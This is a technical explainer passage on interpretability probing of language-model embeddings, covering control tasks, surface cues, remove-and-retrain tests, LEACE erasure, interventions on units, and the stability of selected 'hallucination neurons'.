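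Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes had higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because a word's identity is easier to read from it.

In a restriction test, the full probe can memorise more than the top-k probe. Durrani and colleagues (2020) measured the selectivity of both, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. On part-of-speech tagging with BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 with all 9,984 coordinates to 31.68 with the top 400. Accuracy on the real task was nearly the same, so most of the increase came from control accuracy, which fell from about 82% to 64%. They took the increase as evidence that their selection worked. But a probe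 on any 400 coordinates has far fewer weights than the full probe, so a random 400 might show a similar increase. To test the ranking this way, they would also need to measure selectivity for random sets.

Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how AI models work internally, presents them as one. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, whereas it has only one label in a control task. The best possible control-task model memorises words and guesses the most frequent label for new ones.

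*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the reverse. To explain this, the paper questions the assumption that embeddings can't encode random labels. The labels depend only on the word, so an embedding that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easier. Low selectivity therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the real property is missing.

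*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't need a control task to tune the probe. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise words one by one needs a longer message than one that finds a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate.

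Researchers can also make memorising less useful by testing the probe only on words that never appeared in training. Antverg and Belinkov took a milder step and removed any label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any part of the data. This mostly excluded function words such as pronouns, which are easy to memorise because there are few of them.

Control tasks need adjusting for sentence embeddings. If every sentence is different and has its own random label, nothing learned in training can help on the test set, so control accuracy will be at chance for any probe. It is more useful to assign random labels to something that recurs across sentences, such as the main verb. Every sentence with a form of "flow" then gets the same label, and control accuracy measures how well the probe can identify verbs.

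### Sentence length and other surface cues

Some features of a sentence change along with the property. Negation, for example, usually adds words: "The river flows" becomes "The river does not flow". Suppose affirmative sentences in a dataset average eight words and negated ones ten, with a standard deviation of one word in each group. Labeling sentences longer than nine words negated and the rest affirmative would be right about 84% of the time (treating length as continuous). A coordinate that records only length would therefore appear to encode negation.

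None of the earlier safeguards would catch the difference in length. It is in both the training and test data, so ranking inside each fold doesn't remove it, and neither does keeping pairs together. Coordinates that encode length would beat random sets of coordinates. They would also do badly on a control task with random labels, which would make selectivity look high.

The simplest check is to train a classifier on only the suspected cue. Its accuracy can replace chance in the formula for chance-corrected retention. Suppose the full probe scores 95%, the top ten coordinates score 86%, and a classifier given only length scores 84%. With a chance accuracy of 50%, retention is (86 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 80%. With the length classifier's 84% in place of chance, it is (86 − 84)/(95 − 84), or 18%.

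A second check looks for the cue within a single class. Datta and Miranda Soberanis suspected that their blood samples differed according to when people joined the study. They tested whether gene expression could predict the recruitment wave among patients alone, so that the diagnosis couldn't help the prediction. They found a difference between waves. A researcher studying negation could train a probe to separate long from short affirmative sentences using the top ten coordinates. If it succeeds, those coordinates carry length, whether or not they also carry negation.

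To find out whether the top-ranked dimensions carry negation as well as sentence length, the researcher needs negated and non-negated sentences of the same length, such as "The river does not flow" and "The river does indeed flow", which both have five words. The sentences should also match in number of tokens, which can differ even when the word counts are the same.

Testing a probe on data from another source can reveal cues that nobody thought to measure. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without that reasoning would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on different tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks that needed a different type. Some of what the probes learned therefore transferred, but part of their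 accuracy depended on the task.

### Good probes and good rankings

One method's top ten coordinates may score higher than another's because the method has a better ranking or because it uses a better probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated these two effects in the experiment described earlier, which paired every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe.

They used seven rankings: probe weights, greedy Gaussian selection and difference of means, each in forward and reverse order, plus a random order. Their 156 combinations came from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT. With sets of up to 150 coordinates, the results fell into three patterns:

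| Pattern | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every forward ranking beats random order, which beats every reversed ranking | Definiteness in Bulgarian, layer 7 |
| Gaussian ahead | Beyond some k, the Gaussian probe with a random or reversed ranking beats the linear probe with its own forward ranking | Part of speech in Hindi, layer 12 |
| Linear ahead | The linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beats the Gaussian probe with its own forward ranking | Animacy in Russian, layer 2 |

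Antverg and Belinkov set their clustering algorithm to sort the combinations into three groups, so the number of groups isn't a finding. The reversals are the important result, because a researcher who tested each ranking only with its own probe would have attributed them to the ranking.

Memorising explains some of the Gaussian probe's success. Once the sets were large enough, it was less selective than the linear probe in every combination, whatever the ranking. Most of the part-of-speech tests fell into the "Gaussian ahead" pattern, and part of speech is where memorising function words helps most. The "linear ahead" pattern arose because few or none of the informative coordinates followed a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly. Its accuracy sometimes fell as it received more coordinates, even below the score for always giving the most common label.

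The rankings themselves did contain information. With either probe, forward rankings did significantly better than random order across the combinations, and random order did significantly better than reversed rankings. The mistake is to compare rankings across different probes, as these invented accuracies for ten coordinates show:

| Ranking | Linear probe | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 78% | 84% |
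| Greedy Gaussian | 81% | 88% |
| Random | 70% | 80% |

Testing each ranking only with its own probe gives 78% accuracy for probe weights and 88% for greedy Gaussian selection. Testing both with the same probe reduces the gap from ten points to three or four. The rest of the gap comes from the Gaussian probe, which scores higher with random dimensions than the linear probe does with the dimensions its own weights rank highest.

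A researcher should therefore evaluate a ranking with a probe that did not produce it, and compare rankings only when they are evaluated with the same probe. It is better still to repeat the comparison with a second kind of probe. If the same ranking wins with both, the choice of probe is unlikely to explain the result. If the winner changes, the researcher should report both results, because neither probe is neutral. Ranking by difference of means is useful here because neither probe produced the ranking. A researcher can also judge a ranking without any probe by changing the coordinates inside the model, as Antverg and Belinkov did.

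## Removing the top-ranked coordinates, from the probe and from the model

Keeping only the top-ranked coordinates tests whether they are sufficient for a probe to predict a property. Coordinates can easily be sufficient without being necessary, so a claim that a few of them carry the property also requires showing that a probe does worse when they are removed and only the rest of the vector is left. Testing whether the language model itself uses the coordinates requires intervening on the model.

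### Why the probe needs retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using an experiment on image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, the test accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from giving the old network images unlike any in its training, and only a small part from lost information.

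The remove-and-retrain procedure ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top fraction, and trains a network from scratch. The experiments used five networks for each condition because results vary between runs.

They also tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 coordinates, only four of which carried the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first, and removed coordinates from the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the removed coordinates didn't carry the label. All 16 coordinates shared a strong source of noise, and the original model could use those 12 to cancel it. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

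Masking is a one-sided test of whether the masked coordinates are necessary. A masked probe is still a probe on the remaining coordinates, so if it scores well, the remaining coordinates must carry the property. If it scores badly, the cause could be that they lack the information or that the probe's weights no longer fit, and the researcher has to retrain the probe to find out which.

When a model ignores some of its inputs, as models trained with an L1 penalty often do, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking those inputs before retraining so that the new model can't start using them. This suits their purpose of finding out which inputs the original model relied on. Masking would be a mistake in a removal test on an embedding, because the ignored coordinates may be copies of the removed ones.

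*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found a persistent "blurriness bias" in how the procedure scores pixel-ranking methods. Embedding coordinates have no spatial arrangement to blur, so this bias shouldn't carry over to them.

### Four combinations of results

Suppose the full probe does much better than chance, and the researcher retrains a probe for both tests. The results can combine in four ways:

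| Keeping only the top k | Removing the top k | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | Near chance | The top k are sufficient, and this type of probe can't find the property in the other coordinates. A claim of localisation needs this result. |
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The top k are sufficient, but other coordinates carry the property too. |
| Near chance | Near chance | The top k are necessary, but they work only in combination with other coordinates. |
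| Near chance | High accuracy | The top k are neither sufficient nor necessary. The ranking may have failed, or the property may be spread too thinly for k coordinates to capture. |

In the five-carrier model used earlier to explain random sets, keeping the five carriers gives 95% accuracy and removing them gives 50% (top row).

Both tests can also give scores near chance, though it is less obvious how. Suppose one coordinate is 1 in the present tense and −1 in the past tense, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a second coordinate contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives the tense every time. But the first coordinate scores only 54% on its own, and removing it reduces the score to chance because only noise is left.

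Most real results fall between these extremes, so the size of each change matters. In the earlier model, five coordinates have a δ of 0.75 and the other 763 have a δ of 0.1, where δ is half the gap between the means of the two tenses. The five strong coordinates score 95% on their own, but the other 763 score Φ(0.1 × √763), or 99.7%. Removing the five strongest therefore lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

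When k is small, a removal test leaves the probe with nearly the whole vector, so it is worth removing larger and larger sets to see when accuracy falls. In the five-carrier model, accuracy drops to chance once the top five coordinates are removed. In the even-spread model, it is still 95% when only the last 30 of the 768 coordinates remain. Hooker and colleagues likewise measured accuracy at several levels of removal, because accuracy may not fall until a whole group of redundant inputs is removed.

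### When informative coordinates have copies

Suppose we replace five of the useless coordinates with exact copies of the five carriers, one copy of each. The vector still has 768 coordinates, but ten of them are now informative.

| Coordinates available to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 768 | 95% |
| The five carriers | 95% |
| All except the five carriers | 95% |
| All except the carriers and their copies | 50% |
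| A random five | usually 50% |

The five carriers have a retained accuracy of 100%. They would also beat nearly all random sets of the same size, because about 94% of those sets contain none of the ten informative coordinates. Deleting the five carriers would not hide a sentence's tense at all, but a researcher who ran only these two tests might conclude that they held all the information about it.

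Masking the carriers could make them look necessary or unnecessary, depending on the probe's regularization penalty. Accuracy would fall to 50% if an L1 probe had put all its weight on the carriers, but stay at 95% if an L2 probe had spread its weight across the carriers and their copies. Retraining the probe without the carriers gives 95% accuracy in both cases.

Real copies are rarely exact. If each copy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe still scores 93% without the originals. The removal test then shows a two-point drop, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the carriers are special.

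The number of coordinates the researcher has to remove depends on the ranking method. Difference of means puts all ten informative coordinates at the top, so removing the top ten is enough. Greedy selection could put the copies anywhere in the ranking. The researcher can rank the remaining coordinates again after each removal and continue until a retrained probe scores near chance, which would take two rounds here.

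A well-known precedent is a 2001 brain-imaging study in which Haxby and colleagues scanned people looking at pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses, cats and shoes. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, which reuses data from six of the participants, describes 12 scanning runs, with each category shown for 24 seconds per run. Haxby and colleagues studied the ventral temporal cortex, part of the brain's visual system, where earlier work had linked each category to the region that responded to it most strongly.

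Researchers could still identify a category after leaving out the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) that responded to it most. According to *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, they showed that a category's distinctive pattern extends even into areas that respond most strongly to other categories. The most responsive voxels correspond to top-ranked coordinates, so this is a case where accuracy stays high after removal. As with a probe, identifying the category from the remaining voxels doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses them.

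### Dropping coordinates or erasing a direction

If a property is spread over many coordinates, dropping enough of them to remove it will destroy much of the other information in the vector. An alternative is to erase a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method for doing this with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It proves that a linear probe trained with a standard (convex) loss can do no better than ignoring the vector if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The method therefore makes the means equal, using the formula

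r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a vector and μ is the mean of all the vectors. W transforms the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ converts this part back to the original units so it can be subtracted. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that with two labels, the method removes at most one direction.

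In the even-spread model, where each coordinate averages 0.3 in the present tense and −0.3 in the past, the formula subtracts the average of a vector's 768 coordinates from each of them. That average is about 0.3 for a present-tense sentence and −0.3 for a past-tense one, so subtracting it makes the means for the two tenses equal. Accuracy falls to 50%, and the other 767 directions are unchanged. Dropping coordinates instead would reduce accuracy to 50% only after all 768 were gone. A property can therefore occupy a single direction without being concentrated in a few coordinates.

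*LEACE* tested the method on BERT's embeddings of short biographies. After the method erased gender, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Making the means equal doesn't always remove all the information. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in past-tense sentences, but is −9 in 10% of present-tense sentences and 1 in the others. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But if the tenses are equally common, a threshold of 0.5 on this coordinate classifies 95% of sentences correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that a linear score can still have an AUC above chance when the means are equal, and in this example the AUC is 0.9. Means that are equal overall can also differ within a subgroup, such as people with the same profession.

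Removing coordinates can reduce a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of well-chosen directions. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. In a version with 768 coordinates, they removed the 164 directions along which the vectors varied least. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell only from 91.2% to 91.1%. When they removed 164 of the original coordinates at random, it fell to 89.3% on average over 500 draws. The dispensable directions were combinations of many coordinates, so removing whole coordinates also removed useful information.

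### Changing coordinates while the model runs

In an intervention, the researcher changes some coordinates partway through the model and lets the remaining layers compute the output from the altered vector. There are three common ways to choose the new values. Suppose a coordinate averages 5 for present-tense verbs and 3 for past-tense verbs, and the two tenses are equally common.

- Zeroing sets the coordinate to 0, which may be far from its usual value in either tense.
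- Mean replacement sets it to 4, the average over all verbs.
- Shifting moves it towards the other tense's mean. For a present-tense verb this means subtracting 2, so a value of 5.5 becomes 3.5.

The first two methods try to delete the information about tense, while shifting replaces it with the wrong information, so the results can be very different. Suppose a model produces a present-tense verb if the sum of ten coordinates is positive and a past-tense verb if it is negative. Each coordinate is 1 in the present tense and −1 in the past. If the verb is in the present tense, zeroing nine coordinates leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change, even though all ten coordinates affect it equally. Shifting only six of them to −1 instead gives a sum of −2, which changes the tense.

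### Turning masculine words feminine

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing with shifting in multilingual BERT, using English, Spanish and French. They took the top k coordinates from each of their rankings and changed them in one layer, for every word in the sentence that had the attribute. Then they checked which word the model produced. To shift a word from value z to value z′, such as from masculine to feminine, they changed each selected coordinate h by the formula

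h → h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

where q(z) and q(z′) are the coordinate's means for the two values. The multiplier α is largest for the highest-ranked coordinate and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. They set the maximum at 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on separate data. Lower values changed the attribute less often, while higher values caused more unrelated errors.

An intervention on gender should change a word's gender and keep its lemma, or dictionary form. They therefore reported both the share of predictions that were wrong and the share that had the right lemma but the wrong value of the attribute. These are the results for Spanish gender in layer 2, after changing the top 50 of 768 coordinates as ranked by difference of means:

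| Intervention | Wrong word | Right lemma, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 1% | 0% |
| Shifting | 49% | 37% |

Both columns are percentages of all predictions, so about three-quarters of the errors caused by shifting were of the intended kind.

Zeroing coordinates was ineffective in most of their tests. They could typically zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or "if". With 600 to 700 coordinates zeroed, it often produced meaningless punctuation. In some tests, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

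With shifting, the rankings behaved as expected. The top-ranked coordinates had the largest effect, random ones had little, and the lowest-ranked ones had none. This table gives the share of predictions with the right lemma and the wrong value at the point where changing more coordinates stopped helping, along with the number of coordinates changed:

| Attribute and layer | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Difference of means |
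|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probing accuracy had generally been highest with greedy Gaussian selection, especially on small sets, but the method did worst in all four of these rows. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a vector encodes overlaps with the information the model uses but isn't identical to it. A coordinate can help a probe predict gender even if later layers make little use of it.

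They also conclude that difference of means is the best of the three rankings at finding coordinates the model uses. But the design favours this ranking, because the formula shifts each coordinate in proportion to its difference in means. For an attribute with two values, the ranking therefore selects exactly the coordinates that shift most. The experiment is good evidence that those coordinates can change a word's gender, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them more than on the coordinates the other rankings select.

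The size of the shifts is another limitation. With a multiplier of 8, a coordinate that averages 5 in the present tense and 3 in the past would move from 5 to −11, far outside its normal range for either tense. Shifting, like zeroing, can therefore create unnatural vectors. Checking the lemma helps, because a broken vector would be unlikely to produce the same word in a different gender over a third of the time.

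### Why zeroing can miss coordinates that matter

If zeroing a set of coordinates has no effect, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use them. In the example with ten coordinates, that conclusion would be wrong. There are several reasons to treat such a result as weak evidence:

- Other coordinates may carry the same information, so the model can still produce the right output without the zeroed ones.
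- Zero may be close to the coordinate's normal value. If a coordinate averages 0.1 in one tense and −0.1 in the other, zeroing it hardly changes anything.
- The task may be too easy. Antverg and Belinkov didn't hide any words from the model, so it could often reproduce a word just by identifying it from the remaining coordinates.

A failed shift is stronger evidence, since it gives the model the wrong information and still doesn't change the output. But the unchanged coordinates can outweigh the shifted ones, as they would if the researcher shifted only four of the ten coordinates in the example. Trying larger sets and larger shifts can help rule this out, as long as the errors are still of the intended kind.

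### Coordinates that detect AI-written text

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports a restriction test and interventions, though the interventions weren't in a running model. The restriction test, described earlier, found that fewer than 1% of the coordinates were enough to tell most AI-written text from human-written text. For the interventions, the researchers selected 53 to 92 coordinates in each training fold and tested the effects on a separate probe, which they had trained on all 9,216 coordinates and then left unchanged.

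Replacing the selected coordinates with their means mostly barely changed the probe's accuracy. It fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six AI models that had generated the text. For the sixth, Cohere, it fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random coordinates. The probe was not retrained, but its high accuracy with the selected coordinates masked is enough to show that the others carry the signal. The selected coordinates are therefore sufficient for most of the accuracy but not necessary for it.

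The researchers also used patching, which copies values from one example into another. They replaced the selected coordinates of a human-written text with those of an AI-written text from the same domain, such as news or Reddit posts, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed to "AI". They also copied coordinates from human-written texts into AI-written ones.

| Direction of patching | Answers that changed | Compared with random coordinates |
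|---|---|---|
| AI values into human-written text | 1.07–8.15% | 10–16 times as many |
| Human values into AI-written text | 0.65–5.74% | 7–12 times as many |

The study describes the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". "Easy" seems too strong, because even in the most successful case the probe's answer stayed the same for more than 90% of texts. The researchers argue that the comparison with random coordinates is more informative than the raw percentages, since each patch changed less than 1% of the coordinates the probe used.

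The researchers ran BERT once, saved its vectors and patched the saved copies, although patching is often done on a running model. The edits could therefore change the probe's answers but not anything BERT computed. They show which coordinates this probe relies on, which the researchers could also have estimated from its weights. Another probe had selected the patched coordinates by giving them non-zero weights, so they probably had larger weights in this probe than random coordinates did. If so, patching them would change more answers than patching random ones, whether or not BERT uses them.

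### Units that matter for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, intervened in running models. They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and ranked the coordinates (which they call units) by how much more strongly each responded to the sentences. They measured this with a t-test, which compares the difference in means with the variation within each group. The ranking covered the output of every layer, or 131,072 units in a model such as Llama 3 8B.

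They then switched off (ablated) between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they ablated three random sets of the same size from the remaining units. Even the smallest ablation of language units, about 164 units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, caused a notable drop in performance. The effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation) was 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. With the top 1% of language units ablated, models completed "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while models with random units ablated nearly always wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

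This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these units than a probe's accuracy would be, but it doesn't show why they matter. The random units were drawn from the rest of the model, so they may have differed from the language units in layer or in the typical size of their values. Switching off units with large values could damage a model regardless of what those units represent.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that the size of the values does matter in image classifiers. In each layer of four networks, they divided the units into 16 equal groups by how strongly they preferred one kind of image, such as bookcases, and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group and separately zeroed each group in the running network. Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the chosen kind of image than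 to others. But zeroing damaged recognition of that kind most when the units both preferred it and were highly active. Zeroing the units that preferred other images had no effect on recognising it, even though those units were among the best for probes.

A fairer control would therefore use random sets of units matched to the language units by layer and activity. Showing that ablation harmed language more than other abilities would also help. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because a model that can't understand sentences can't do any task presented in words. Among language tasks, the damage was much greater for judging grammatical acceptability and sentiment than for some tests of inference.

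They used the same approach to look for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people's beliefs. For reasoning, they ranked units by the difference in their responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems, then tested whether ablating the top 1% did more harm on harder maths questions. Only three of ten models showed convincing specialisation for reasoning, and four of ten did for beliefs. The researchers tested each ability on a single benchmark and always ablated 1% of the units, so they may have missed specialised sets of a different size.

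### Erasing a property from every layer

Erasing directions from a running model doesn't require choosing coordinates. *LEACE* did this with part of speech in BERT, one layer at a time, and compared its method with iterative nullspace projection, an older method that trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats. After 20 rounds, the older method had removed 360 of 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that could be needed to make the means of 18 tags equal.

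The older method harmed BERT's word predictions most when applied to layer 6, while LEACE harmed them most at layer 11. But the older method removed almost half of the vector's dimensions, so we can't be confident that losing part of speech caused the damage at layer 6. Linear probes for part of speech do best on layers earlier than 11, which is another example of information being easiest to read at a different layer from the one where it has the most effect.

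*LEACE* also erased part of speech from every layer of seven language models at once. It measured how well they predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. These are the results for two of the models, including a comparison with SAL, a method that erases the same information but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates:

| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
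| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Erasing random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Erasing part of speech with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Erasing part of speech with SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Predicting from word-piece frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than erasing the same number of random directions, which suggests that the models rely heavily on part of speech. But SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model, presumably because it also disrupted other information. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE may have disrupted other information too, since it left Pythia 6.9B worse at predicting text than a method that ignores context.

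## Whether the selected coordinates are stable and unique

A top-k set can beat every random set and still be one of many sets that work equally well. Suppose ten separate signals of tense each appear in two nearly identical coordinates, and the other 748 coordinates carry no information about tense. Taking one coordinate from each pair gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of ten with nearly the same accuracy. Random sets of ten almost never include one from every pair, so any of the 1,024 would pass the random-set control. A researcher who reports one of them as "the tense coordinates" has chosen arbitrarily among these sets, even though the chosen set captures the right signals.

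A removal test would expose the copies. Another warning sign is that the selection changes when the researcher repeats it on slightly different data.

### How an L1 penalty chooses between near-copies

In one of those pairs, for example, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each tense, and their correlation within each tense is 0.95. The first averages 0.75 in the present tense and −0.75 in the past, while the second averages 0.73 and −0.73. Used alone, they classify tense with 77.3% and 76.7% accuracy.

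If a researcher starts with a very strong L1 penalty and relaxes it, the first coordinate to get a non-zero weight is the one with the larger gap between tenses in the training sample. Here is how often that is the wrong one, with 100 sentences in each tense:

1. The difference between the two coordinates' values has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or 0.316.
2. Its average over 200 sentences has a standard error of 0.316/√200, or 0.022.
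3. The true difference is only 0.02, so the sample favours the slightly worse coordinate about 19% of the time.

With 2,000 sentences, this falls to about 0.2%. But if the two coordinates are equally good, each is equally likely to be selected, however much data there is.

### Measuring overlap between selections

The usual measure of stability is Jaccard overlap, the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. In the example with ten pairs, two runs that each chose one coordinate from every pair at random would have about the same overlap, even though both had found all ten signals. A low overlap therefore doesn't mean that the probe has found only noise.

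Two random sets of k coordinates out of d share k²/d by chance on average, so two sets of 100 from 768 share about 13, a Jaccard overlap of 0.07. Two random sets of ten from a pool of 348,160 neurons share only 0.0003 on average. If two such sets share one neuron, that is far more overlap than chance predicts, but nine of the ten neurons in each set still differ.

The overlap also depends on the settings. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* measured how consistently an L1 probe selected coordinates across 15 draws of the data. These are the results for detecting text written by GPT-4, with 7,500 texts per draw:

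| L1 penalty | Strongest | | | | | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates selected | 18 | 44 | 80 | 123 | 179 | 283 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.808 | 0.799 | 0.751 | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.535 |

Sample size had a large effect too. At the penalty that selected 80 coordinates, the overlap was only 0.433 with 1,000 texts per draw. Part of the increase with larger samples may come from reusing the same texts, since only 10,000 were available and any two draws of 7,500 must have shared many of them. The researchers also chose the penalty and sample size that gave the highest worst-case overlap across six text generators, among settings that selected at least 50 coordinates. The overlaps they report for their main experiments, 0.67 to 0.76, are therefore somewhat inflated.

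### The hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claimed that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's feedforward neurons can predict whether its answer will be false. They asked models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions with only correct answers and 1,000 with only wrong ones. For each answer, they measured every neuron's contribution relative to its layer's total output. They trained an L1 probe on these contributions and kept the neurons with positive weights. On Gemma 3 4B, a probe using these "H-Neurons" was 76.9% accurate on TriviaQA, versus 62.0% for a probe using the same number of random neurons.

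They also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models ran. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, for example more willing to accept a false premise or abandon a correct answer when challenged. The paper does not describe a random-neuron control for these interventions or a check that the probe would select the same neurons again.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* re-examined the claim using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. It proposes five diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons:

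| Diagnostic | What it measures | Result that raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Each selected neuron's strongest correlation with any unselected one | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of selected neurons |
| Bootstrap stability | Mean Jaccard overlap between selections from at least five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | Share of the L1 selection that is also among the same number of top neurons in an L2 probe | Below 50% |
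| Intervention | Effect of zeroing or doubling the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold |
| Other datasets and models | Jaccard overlap between separately selected sets | At or near zero |

A bootstrap sample is a set of examples drawn at random with replacement from the training data, so some examples appear more than once and others are missing.

Gemma's selected neurons failed the first three diagnostics on all three question datasets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine.

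| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 | Bootstrap overlap | In both L1 and L2 selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate outside the set. The probes still detected false answers well on two of the datasets, with AUCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.974 on BioASQ. On NQ-Open, the AUC was only 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another. These results fit the paper's conclusion that the neurons are predictive but are not the signal's only location.

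The new study's claim to have exceeded the original detection results is less convincing. It compares the original gap of 14.9 points on TriviaQA, which is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons, with its own gap of 0.311, which is the AUC minus 0.5. These measure different things, and the new study reports no detection result for random neurons. It also attributes the original figures to a different model family, although they match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B.

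### The random baseline in the intervention

The re-examination says that zeroing the selected neurons had a significant causal effect beyond random baselines. These are the accuracies on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
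| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The last column presumably gives the accuracy after zeroing random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and zeroing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random ones raised it by 1.8. The 0.9-point drop is unremarkable because it is smaller than the change from zeroing random neurons.

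The paper doesn't show that the selected neurons have a special causal role. The significance test compared the zeroed model only with the unchanged one, and the paper gives no spread for the random results, so readers can't tell whether the selected neurons had an unusual effect. Switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy, but here it fell. The model may have refused to answer more often, which would lower accuracy because the study counts refusals as incorrect.

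### How much the thresholds mean

The paper calls its thresholds "empirical guidelines" and recommends a systematic study to improve them. They are conventions, and each has its own weakness.

A correlation above 0.7 doesn't prove that two neurons are interchangeable. In the four-coordinate example, coordinates 3 and 4 had a correlation of 0.8 within each tense, but coordinate 4 contained no information about tense. A more direct test would replace each selected neuron with its closest correlate, retrain the probe and see whether accuracy holds. It would also help to know how many unselected neurons have a correlate above 0.7, since correlations that high could be common in the model.

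The bootstrap's threshold, a Jaccard overlap of 0.7, is stricter than it sounds, because two sets of equal size must share about 82% of their members to reach it. Sets of four neurons would have to be identical, since sharing three gives only 0.6. On BioASQ, an overlap of 0.69 just fails, although the overlap expected by chance is practically zero.

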